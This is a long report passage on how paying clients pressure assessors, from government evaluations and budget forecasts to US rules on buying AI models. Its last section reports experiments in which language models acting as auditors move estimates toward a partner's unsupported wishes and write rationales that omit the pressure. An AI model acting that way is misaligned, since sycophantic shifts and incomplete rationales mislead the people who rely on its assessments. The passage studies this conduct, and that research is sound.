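Pressure was easiest to see at the drafting stage. About half of the respondents said officials had asked for at least one change that would affect how readers interpreted the findings or how much weight they gave them. Of the 89 who described their response, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. Yet reports that officials had tried to change were not reliably more favourable than the rest. In their comments, researchers mostly said they had conceded on wording but not on substance.

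The early stage mattered much more.

| Who set the research questions | Reports | Share that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| The government alone | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the questions caused the favourable answers. Ministries may write precise questions for programmes they have good reason to think are working, and a supportive report may be right. Still, the researchers' comments show how the way a question is set can determine the answer in advance. One, who was running an experiment, said officials would not allow a comparison with a realistic control group, which left a result "not worth having". The same restriction would raise the ministry's estimate from 40,000 jobs back to 100,000. Another said officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies,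 which made sites sympathetic to the policy more likely to appear.

Some of this contact is legitimate. Officials know the programme and can correct real mistakes, so Pleger and Sager (2016) argue that anyone studying contract research has to distinguish types of influence. The GV314 Group couldn't see officials' motives, so it judged them by the pattern of their behaviour.

The survey also relies on academics' accounts of their own integrity, and academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure. When the group first approached commercial researchers, none replied. Of the 215 published reports the group coded, 62% of those written by government staff were favourable, compared with 58% of those by consultants and 52% of those by academics. These gaps are too small to be conclusive, but their order is what one would expect if a reputation outside government helps an assessor resist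 pressure. A company that sells AI assessments to ministries resembles the consultants more than the academics.

Vaganay (2014) points out in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?* that in most mature welfare states the organisation that designed a policy also sponsors its evaluation. Research on clinical trials has repeatedly found that this kind of arrangement can exaggerate a treatment's effect.

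### Forecasts that governments make for their own use

Budget forecasts test the objection more fairly than evaluations do. A government plans its spending around them, so it suffers if they are wrong, and within a few years anyone can compare them with what happened.

In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel (not the Frankel of the 2002 audit-fee study) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, most of them European. On average, forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Forecasts of economic growth showed the same pattern. Errors normally grow as forecasts look further ahead, but honest errors should fall on both sides and roughly cancel out. The three-year bias in the United States and Britain was around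 3% of GDP, about the size of their average deficits, so in effect both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

Some of this has innocent explanations. A government may publish its target as its forecast and then spend more than planned. Many of the three-year series also cover only 2001 to 2009, so they end in a severe recession that few forecasters of any kind expected.

Two other findings are harder to explain away. First, euro countries, which are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP under the Stability and Growth Pact, made more optimistic forecasts in booms. For each percentage point by which output exceeded its trend, their forecasts for two and three years ahead became more optimistic by about half a percentage point of GDP. A follow-up paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries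 with deficits above the limit forecast that they would fall below it. Frankel interprets this as political leaders meeting the target by adjusting the forecast. Second, a 2005 study of Japan by Masahiro Ashiya, which Frankel cites, found that official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high at a horizon of 16 months and significantly less accurate than private forecasts.

So governments do mislead themselves, or some officials mislead others, even about numbers the government needs, and this does damage. SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, published an analysis of EU countries from 1998 to 2019 that found optimism about growth led to noticeably worse budgets, especially when it accumulated over several years.

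In 2001, the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel considers this forecast a major reason the White House could persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon became a $5 trillion deficit. The executive used the forecast for its own planning but also to win a vote, like the ministry that publishes its jobs figure.

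### Giving the forecast to somebody else

Chile was the main exception in Frankel's data. Its budget rule allows for the state of the economy, so someone has to decide how much of a deficit is temporary. Since 2000 that judgement has depended on long-run trends estimated by independent panels of experts. Politicians can't overrule these estimates by declaring that a boom will last. Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in good years. But Chile is only one country, and copper prices rose strongly from 2003 to 2008. An unexpected rise would make almost any forecast of its budget look cautious.

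More countries have tried a weaker version of this, the independent fiscal council, a non-partisan public body that produces the budget forecasts or, more often, checks the government's. In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (working paper 2018, journal version 2019), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues counted 39 councils at the end of 2016. Two-thirds had opened after 2007, many because EU law required an independent body to monitor national budget rules.

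Beetsma and colleagues tested whether councils improved forecasts in 27 EU countries. In a simple comparison, budget forecasts were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP where a council existed. After they adjusted for fixed differences between countries, events that affected every country in the same year, and the strength of budget rules, the effect on optimism was weak. It was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, and only when they allowed two years for the council to take effect. Accuracy improved more clearly. With a council, the typical error in either direction was smaller by about 1% of GDP, a difference equal to two-thirds of the average error, although this estimate is also imprecise. Like Frankel, they found that stricter budget rules went with more optimistic budget forecasts.

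Councils had no clear effect on growth forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest this is because many organisations forecast growth, so a government whose forecast is far from the others stands out, whereas only the government has the information to forecast its own budget well. If they are right, a second assessor is most useful where the payer controls the data, as the ministry does with its records of trainees.

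They also looked for the features that make a council effective, including legal independence and a protected budget, but couldn't identify any, possibly because there were too few councils to compare. The evidence for any particular protection is therefore weaker than the evidence that governments need some. Hungary's experience suggests that a protected budget matters. Its fiscal council opened in 2009 and criticised the new government's budget plans in 2010. Parliament then cut off the council's funding, and its expert staff lost their jobs.

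### S&P and the downgrade of the United States

An auditor that displeases a company may lose the client. An assessor paid by a government faces further risks, because the government also writes the assessor's rules, appoints its regulator and can take the assessor to court.

In August 2011 S&P lowered its rating of US government debt from AAA to AA+. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that before the financial crisis it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities to win business and had lied when it said that its ratings were free of conflicts of interest. S&P replied that the suit was punishment for the downgrade.

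S&P's evidence came largely from Harold McGraw, chairman of its parent company. He said in a court filing that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, had called him days after the downgrade and said that the company would have to answer for it and that there would be a "response" (Carrier Management, 2015). S&P also complained of unfair treatment, and the NZ Herald noted that the Justice Department had not sued any other rating agency.

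Geithner denied making any threat. BuzzFeed reported that the government's lawyers said the investigation had begun almost two years before the downgrade and was unrelated to it. In his remarks on the settlement, Attorney General Eric Holder said the investigation began in November 2009. Carrier Management's source also gave an ordinary explanation for the timing of the suit, saying that settlement talks in late 2012 had failed because S&P refused to admit wrongdoing.

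The two sides settled in February 2015. S&P paid $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, and agreed to a statement of facts about its conduct. It also had to formally withdraw its claim of retaliation, according to the Justice Department, and it acknowledged that it had so far found no evidence for it. In an interview clip broadcast by Zarroli, Holder said that the parties had examined 290 million documents without finding any.

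The date of the investigation is strong evidence that the downgrade didn't start it. It is weaker evidence about whether the downgrade affected the later decision to sue or how much money the department demanded. The retraction adds little, because S&P gave it as part of a deal that ended an expensive case. The lawyer Steven Lofchie, commenting in *S&P Reaches Settlement with DOJ*, found it curious that the government had insisted on the retraction, since the claim had no bearing on whether S&P was guilty. Moody's still rated the United States AAA when it paid almost $864 million to settle similar claims in January 2017, which supports the government's side. On balance, retaliation looks unlikely to have been the main reason for the suit, and S&P's conduct deserved serious scrutiny whatever the motive.

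The next agency to consider a downgrade may not see it that way. Avoiding a government's anger adds to *G*, the agency's gain from shading its judgement. If an agency thought that an honest downgrade carried even a 1% chance of a bill the size of S&P's, the expected cost would be $13.75 million, or 27.5 times the $500,000 gain in the earlier example. The agency could make this calculation without any threat from the government. An AI supplier would have similar worries about a ministry whose government sets the procurement rules and tests the supplier's models.

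### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the government whose economy it measures. On 1 August 2025 it reported unexpectedly slow job growth for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The bureau revises its figures every month because some employers report their payroll numbers late. President Trump accused its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the report and dismissed her. He offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

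Trump's first choice to replace her was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had attacked the bureau's methods. The White House withdrew his nomination that September. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. Matsumoto is a career economist who joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. Mutikani thought the appointment might ease concerns about trust.

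The bureau had announced the release date in advance, so the White House couldn't hold back the bad number, and it came out on time. The four-year term did not protect the commissioner, because the law lets the president end it sooner. Nothing in this episode shows that anyone at the bureau has slanted a figure since. But every later commissioner and the users of the statistics know what happened after an unwelcome report. A reasonable outsider now has a reason, which did not exist in July 2025, to doubt a strong jobs figure even if it is accurate.

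### How the Government Accountability Office works

Public bodies that assess governments usually depend on some combination of three protections: a long fixed term for the person in charge, funding and instructions from the legislature, and publication that the subject can't prevent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has all three. Congress created it in 1921 to audit federal agencies, and it now has nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press report.

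The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, serves for 15 years and can't be reappointed. That is longer than any president can serve, and the ban on reappointment removes the incentive to please others to win a second term. A commission of ten senior members of Congress from both parties recommends at least three candidates. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty. The president has to sign that resolution unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

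Congress sets the GAO's budget and asks for most of its work. The agencies under audit neither choose nor pay the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment set up the same arrangement for polluting plants. This arrangement helped the GAO in 2025, when the White House tried to place a team from its Department of Government Efficiency inside the office. The GAO refused, saying it belongs to the legislative branch (Colorado Politics, *Senate and Trump on a collision course*, 2025). Within the executive branch, Trump fired or demoted at least 20 inspectors general, the officials who investigate agencies from the inside.

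**Publication.** The GAO gives an agency time to comment on a draft report, usually up to 30 days, and prints the comments alongside its findings so readers can judge any disagreement. The member of Congress who requested a report can delay its release by no more than 30 days. British evaluators have had no such guarantee of publication. One told the GV314 Group that after a change of government the department "buried" a report among its historical research. A ministry that can bury reports can shop for assessments as issuers shop for ratings.

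These protections have let the GAO keep publishing unwelcome findings. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the GAO had identified 12 cases in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts the president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. In November the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit that turned out to be unsuitable.

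Publishing a finding doesn't force anyone to act on it. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to treat the GAO's opinions as non-binding, and said that the GAO "shouldn't exist". The Impoundment Control Act lets the comptroller general sue to release withheld money, and in 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that nobody else may be able to sue (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). By mid-November 2026 the GAO had still not sued.

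### The vacancy at the top

A long term protects an assessor only until it ends. Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general expired in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Williams Brown, became acting comptroller general. In November 2026, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, the White House nominated Eric Ueland, who was Vought's deputy at OMB. If the Senate confirms him, he will lead the GAO until about 2041, after serving in an office whose spending decisions the GAO has repeatedly found illegal.

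The ten-member commission never met to discuss candidates. Dodaro and his predecessor David Walker wrote that the law requires a list of at least three names from the commission, and that every appointment since 1980 had followed that process. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was unsure it had followed all of the spirit, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

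Ueland told senators that he would act in a nonpartisan way and was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He distanced himself from Vought's view that the GAO shouldn't exist, and said he had deliberately not read the GAO's findings against OMB so as not to prejudge them. He may be sincere, but the dispute over the appointment doesn't depend on that. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees argued that if one party regards the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", and that its staff could go on doing rigorous work that Congress no longer believed. The GAO would then have lost independence in appearance, even if no one had changed a finding.

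A Senate committee approved the nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The full Senate had not yet voted, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis had blocked an attempt to confirm Ueland alongside a larger group of nominees. If confirmed, Ueland may not serve the full 15-year term. The budget analyst Bobby Kogan, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026), pointed out that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The GAO's independence has depended on both parties accepting the same comptroller general, and the 15-year term offers much less protection if each party replaces the other's choice when it can.

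## What governments can demand of AI suppliers by contract

A company can influence its auditor by choosing it, setting its fee, rehiring it or dismissing it. A government that buys an AI assessment can do the same to its supplier, and can also write the system's standing instructions and pay the supplier to alter the model. The United States is the best-documented case, because since July 2025 the federal government has published much of what it demands of AI suppliers. These demands cover AI purchases in general, so they would also apply if an agency bought an assessment of its own programme.

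### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows agency heads to buy only those large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text in answer to a prompt, whose developers followed two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the end user asks for them or can readily see them.

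The truth-seeking principle, read literally, would help an honest assessor. A model would break it by crediting the ministry's training programme with 100,000 jobs, or by reporting 40,000 without the uncertainty range.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum known as M-26-04, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. It covers every LLM that an executive agency buys, except in national security systems, and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles. They can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the supplier's own bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The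 memorandum sets no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) objected that it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

Some agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) calls for independent testing, including checks that compare a model's answers to matched pairs of prompts. Its mandatory clause also binds subcontractors at every level and applies to advisory services that involve AI, the kind of contract closest to an AI assessment.

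### The Defense Department's and GSA's terms

The Defense Department issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to written notice that an output appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a supplier that refuses to make a required correction. Officials may adapt the template wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase. Lyskawa (2026) reported that the wording is broad enough for officials to apply it unevenly and could deter smaller companies from competing.

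The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, went through three versions of an AI clause in 2026. The March draft would have let the government test a system for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would also have barred suppliers from refusing to produce an output or perform an analysis because of their own discretionary policies, as Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) explains. A supplier bound by this draft would have had much less room to refuse misleading work than human accountants, who can turn down or leave an engagement that they think will mislead people.

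The June draft still required each LLM to be truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". In Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, a contractors' coalition argues that companies reselling or hosting someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

GSA conceded this point. Its final clause, in force since 19 October, requires a supplier to use "reasonable efforts" to build and configure an LLM that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls the new standard substantially more relaxed, but notes that the clause still overrides the supplier's commercial terms.

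GSA did not reduce its own powers to the same extent. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may suspend use "at any time", while the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. If GSA terminates the contract for cause, the supplier's bill for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order.

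### Seven means of influence

| Means | US federal purchasing | Auditing of US public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agencies may buy only LLMs that comply with the two principles, and each agency judges compliance | The audit committee picks the auditor |
| Renewal | Agencies should add the principles to an existing contract before they extend it | The committee decides whether to reappoint |
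| Price | Compliance is a condition of payment, and several suppliers charged $1 for the first year | The committee sets the fee |
| Standing instructions | An agency can add its own instructions to the supplier's | None, since the auditor decides which checks to run |
| Customised models | Suppliers can alter a system to order, and the government owns what they develop specifically for it | None |
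| Complaints about outputs | Users report outputs, and the supplier has to respond | Executives can argue with the auditor but may not coerce or mislead it |
| Termination | An agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation | The committee can dismiss the auditor |

Low first-year prices make renewal unusually important to AI suppliers. Anthropic and other large AI developers sold agencies a year's access for $1 through a GSA programme called OneGov, according to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. A supplier that charged $1 has earned almost nothing, so its return depends on what the client thinks of it when the year ends. Italian audit firms, which discounted their first-year fees, had a milder version of the same incentive to please the client.

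A long contract weakens a government's hold over its supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that some run for a decade or more. A supplier with a contract that long has less reason to fear reporting an unwelcome finding in its second year, much as the comptroller general's 15-year term protects the GAO. But the public also has to live with the contract's omissions for longer. In these states, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.

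A client that can give an AI assessor standing instructions doesn't have to persuade it of anything. The ministry could instruct the system to count every trainee in work a year after the course as a success, and the system would truthfully report 100,000 successes. If the supplier has also adjusted the model for the ministry, an outsider who tests the public version is testing a different assessor.

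Complaints can bias a system's estimates even when every complaint is sincere. Suppose a system makes 100 estimates for a ministry, 50 of them too high and 50 too low. Officials notice the low ones, because those hurt the ministry, and report 30 of them. The supplier confirms the errors and corrects them. Now 50 estimates are too high and 20 are too low, although the officials asked only for accuracy. If the supplier uses the complaints to train its next model, the bias may carry over into assessments that nobody complained about.

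### Who decides, and who hears an appeal

Under the memorandum, the agency that bought the model decides whether it complies. The Defense Department also judges the outputs of the systems it buys, and MeriTalk's account of the department's guidance mentions no outside arbiter. Neither the executive order nor the memorandum provides a way to appeal a finding that an output was biased, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

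Under ordinary federal contract law, a supplier that thinks an agency wrongly terminated its contract can still appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The "reasonable efforts" standard should help it there, because one disputed answer doesn't prove that it failed to make reasonable efforts. It would have far fewer arguments against a test for factors that the government chose.

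A supplier that wins such an appeal usually does not recover the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. Federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience without breach, and a judge who finds that the supplier did not default will usually treat the termination as one of that kind. The supplier is then paid for work done and certain costs. An agency can also let a contract expire, which leaves the supplier with no termination to appeal.

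Suppose the ministry in the earlier example notifies its supplier that the figure of 40,000 jobs is not objective. The supplier could defend the comparison with people who never enrolled, or change the system's settings to count all trainees in work. If the contract is worth $2 million a year with four optional years left, and a dispute would raise the chance of losing all four by 10 percentage points, defending the estimate costs $800,000 in expected revenue. Changing a setting costs almost nothing, and the supplier can tell itself that the client is entitled to define success.

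### Whose slant the rules guard against

The order's supporters have real examples of slanted models. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another system refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if it acts as the client's advocate. A supplier that builds its own politics into a model is also an advocate, though for itself. On this reading, the order's two principles are an independence rule that protects the agency from the assessor's hidden interests.

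The order is also milder than its title suggests. Suppliers can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations, and OMB had to leave them latitude in how they comply. An agency that knows about a model's slant can adjust for it, as informed investors can adjust for ratings shopping.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, put the supporters' argument bluntly during the department's dispute with Anthropic. He said he couldn't trust the outputs of a company so wedded to its own policy preferences, according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*.

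Critics reply that the payer has preferences too, and has announced them. When he signed the order, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, though Vought left that example out of the memorandum's definition. In describing that dogma, the order lists systemic racism among the concepts it treats as distorting a model. But whether a programme treats black and white applicants equally is partly a question of fact, and an official who disliked a finding of discrimination could call it ideological with some support in the order's text.

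FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) quotes a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". If that is right, an official enforcing neutrality has to choose which departures from it to punish. That choice is harder when nobody can check the AI's answer. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton agrees that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity would mean in an assessment of an adversary's intentions.

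GSA's final clause eased some of these worries. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks it leaves officials a little room to "force the hand of a vendor" but much less than the drafts did (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also wants the government to test for bias, but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

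The word "unsolicited" leaves out slanted content that the client asked for. The order's neutrality principle has the same gap, because it permits judgements that the end user prompted or can readily see. For the training programme, the end user is an official at the ministry. The members of parliament who read the report did not write the prompt and may never see it. The neutrality rules, which protect the ministry from its supplier's slant, therefore do not protect parliament from slant the ministry asked for.

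The truth-seeking requirement makes no exception for what the user wants, and as written it would apply to an inflated estimate. But only the agency can enforce the requirement, and it has no reason to do so when the inflated estimate suits it.

### What a supplier stands to lose

In 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump also banned the company's tools across the government. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement as well, so the legislative and judicial branches could no longer buy from the company through those pre-negotiated contracts. The GAO is part of the legislative branch, so an executive agency had narrowed the choice of AI assessors open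 to the office that audits it.

A federal judge has since blocked the government-wide ban. The Department of Health and Human Services had disabled Claude because of the ban, but by October 2026 it was planning a six-month no-bid contract to keep using Claude after the $1 deal ended on 31 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), Anthropic was still asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the supply chain designation.

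The government's payments were small. It paid $1 for the first year, and the department's six-month contract should be worth less than $350,000 if officials used the correct purchasing authority. Anthropic could have called this revenue a tiny fraction of its business, as Andersen's chief executive did with Enron's fees. But the designation also put Anthropic's business with private customers at risk. Michael said he did not want Lockheed Martin using Anthropic's model to design weapons for him. *G*, the gain from pleasing the client, therefore includes business with every company that sells to the government.

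The dispute concerned how the government could use the models, so it isn't evidence that a government has punished a supplier for an unwelcome estimate. But a supplier deciding whether to defend the figure of 40,000 knows what happened to Anthropic, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives it another reason for caution. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its AI policies, which means officials assess the company as well as the model.

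An agency can also depend on its supplier, and may be reluctant to lose a model it has built its work around. The health department justified its new contract by citing the need for continuity. David Timm, a government contracts lawyer quoted by FedScoop, doubted this because the department had managed without Claude during the ban, presumably by using other companies' models. A supplier has little protection if the client can replace it that easily.

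An auditor who fears losing a client feels that pressure while judging the accounts. An AI system has no contract to lose, so commercial pressure affects its answers through people at the supplier, who can change its training, instructions or filters. Unlike an auditor's private reluctance, these changes usually leave records. An agency can request many of those records under M-26-04, but the memorandum does not require it to show them to the people who will rely on the assessment.

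## Whether AI systems bend toward what a client wants

Even if nobody at the supplier adjusts an AI system to keep a contract, the system's answers can be biased in three ways. Its training may have rewarded it for agreeing with whoever asks. The operator's instructions or the wording of a request may steer it. It may also favour the company that built it, regardless of what the client wants.

### Running the same assessment twice

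Nobody can directly observe how much a payer's wishes have shifted a human auditor's figure, because the auditor can't forget the client and redo the audit. The studies of audit fees therefore had to compare different companies, and Moore and colleagues different people.

An AI system can repeat a job with no memory of the first attempt, so a researcher can write paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the result the client hopes for. Suppose the researcher gives an AI system the records of the ministry's training programme 200 times. In half of the runs, a note mentions that the minister has announced 100,000 jobs, and in the other half the figure is 20,000. If the system's estimates average 47,000 jobs in the first half and 39,000 in the second, the announcement moved the estimate by 8,000, because nothing else differed. The researcher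 needs many runs because a model gives somewhat different answers to the same prompt each time.

Paired prompts don't show which figure is right. They also don't detect a bias that appears under both prompts, such as a tendency to overstate what programmes achieve. If the two sets of answers match, that may mean only that the model doesn't respond to the particular detail that differs between the prompts.

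### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to shift its answer toward what the person asking appears to want. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), Sharma and colleagues traced part of the tendency to ratings that rewarded agreement over correctness.

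How often AI systems are sycophantic depends on the subject. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked its Claude models for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic was measuring its own product, and none of these subjects resembles estimating jobs. Still, the variation is a reason not to assume that a low average rate holds for a task nobody has tested.

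Researchers usually test for sycophancy by having a user dispute an answer in conversation. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, used a test much closer to a paid assessment.

### Four challengers and one estimate

Wang asked each model to act as a senior associate, a mid-level auditor, on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. The model had to estimate how much the company should have set aside for unpaid customer bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims. In every case, management had recorded less than the audit team expected, which made the company look healthier. In one, it had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the team expected $1.9 million to $2 million.

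Wang scored the estimates on a scale from 0, management's figure, to 100, the middle of the team's expectation. The experiment covered eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings with 36 first estimates each. When the models saw only management's explanation, the average estimate in each setting was between 83 and 100. Adding three supporting documents moved the average toward management's figure in every setting, by 9 to 70 points, and the change was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve. The models' estimates therefore changed with new evidence, as an auditor's should.

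Wang then challenged the model's estimate, stating each time that there was no new information. In one version, the partner in charge of the audit had reviewed the estimate, thought it too high and wanted the model to reconsider. In others, the partner thought it too low, or the challenger was a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer. Wang also sent a neutral message that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate, to see how much answers changed on a second request. The experiment produced 9,050 second answers. Under auditing standards, a client's unsupported objection is not evidence and should not change the estimate.

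The table gives the average change in points, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. A minus sign means a move toward management's figure. The GPT-6 and Claude models ran at low reasoning effort, and the other two ran with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Finance chief: "too high" | Finance chief: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 (0%) | +8 (8%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
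| GPT-6 Sol | 0 (0%) | +14 (36%) | 0 (0%) | +3 (6%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 (17%) | +16 (94%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (11%) | +10 (44%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 (75%) | +30 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 (94%) | +30 (100%) | −12 (42%) | +4 (33%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −59 (100%) | +77 (100%) | +3 (8%) | +71 (100%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −41 (92%) | +33 (100%) | −6 (33%) | +9 (19%) |

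When the finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet did not lower it in any trial. Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter, although Qwen's estimates also changed a lot after the neutral message.

The partner had much more influence. In the case of the unpaid bills, Sonnet lowered its estimate by an average of 20 points, which would be worth $220,000, though the partner gave no reason for the change. The partner's messages moved estimates significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the twelve settings. Messages from the colleague of equal rank did so in seven, but only three of those results remain significant after correcting for running twelve tests.

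The models also differed in which direction they moved their estimates. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only when the challenger wanted a larger reserve, which is the cautious direction in an audit, and even then they seldom went past the team's expectation. Most of the other settings moved in both directions. Neither a model's size nor its reasoning effort explains this difference. Sol behaved the same way with reasoning off, low and high, while Opus differed from the other two Claude models. An estimate that moves only toward caution is safer for investors, but a partner who keeps asking whether the reserves are too low will still push them up without evidence.

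Wang added the reviewer from another firm to find out why the client's finance chief had failed to sway the models. If the models deferred to people in their own firm, the outside reviewer should have had no more influence than the finance chief. But the reviewer moved estimates about as much as the colleague did, and more than the finance chief in every setting except Astra's, although only four of those differences remain significant after the correction. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people who have a stake in the outcome from people who don't.

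That may not hold outside auditing, because auditing's rules identify the client as the party to doubt. Wang cites a 2026 study by Balakavi in which a model screened sales leads. When a sales representative with an interest in the result contradicted the company's records, the model accepted the representative's account in nearly every case.

When a model revised its estimate, its written rationale usually worked out the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of rationales mentioned the challenger. Someone who read only the final file would usually see the reasoning but not the partner's message.

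### Promotions and job offers

In some trials the partner also mentioned that promotions to manager were coming up and that the model was the leading candidate. In others the finance chief said the company would be hiring an associate controller and praised the model's work. Wang compared these messages with others of the same length that contained an irrelevant remark, such as one about a conference room booking.

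The hints never made a model more compliant. On average, they reduced movement toward the challenger by 5.8 points, and they made the models more likely to refer the matter to a superior (by 41 percentage points) and to describe a threat to independence (by 59 percentage points). Opus described such a threat in every answer to the finance chief's job hint and in none of its answers to the partner's promotion hint. Sonnet did so in 89% and 4% of its answers, respectively, while Astra flagged both hints almost every time.

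The profession's code lists a job with the client as a threat, but not a promotion inside the firm. Opus and Sonnet may therefore have been applying a rule from their training text, which would not help them with a conflict of interest that no code describes. The evidence for the drop in movement is also weaker than the evidence for the warnings. Both hints praised the model, and an early version of the irrelevant remark that contained mild approval reduced movement on its own. The hint had a significant effect relative to that version in only four settings.

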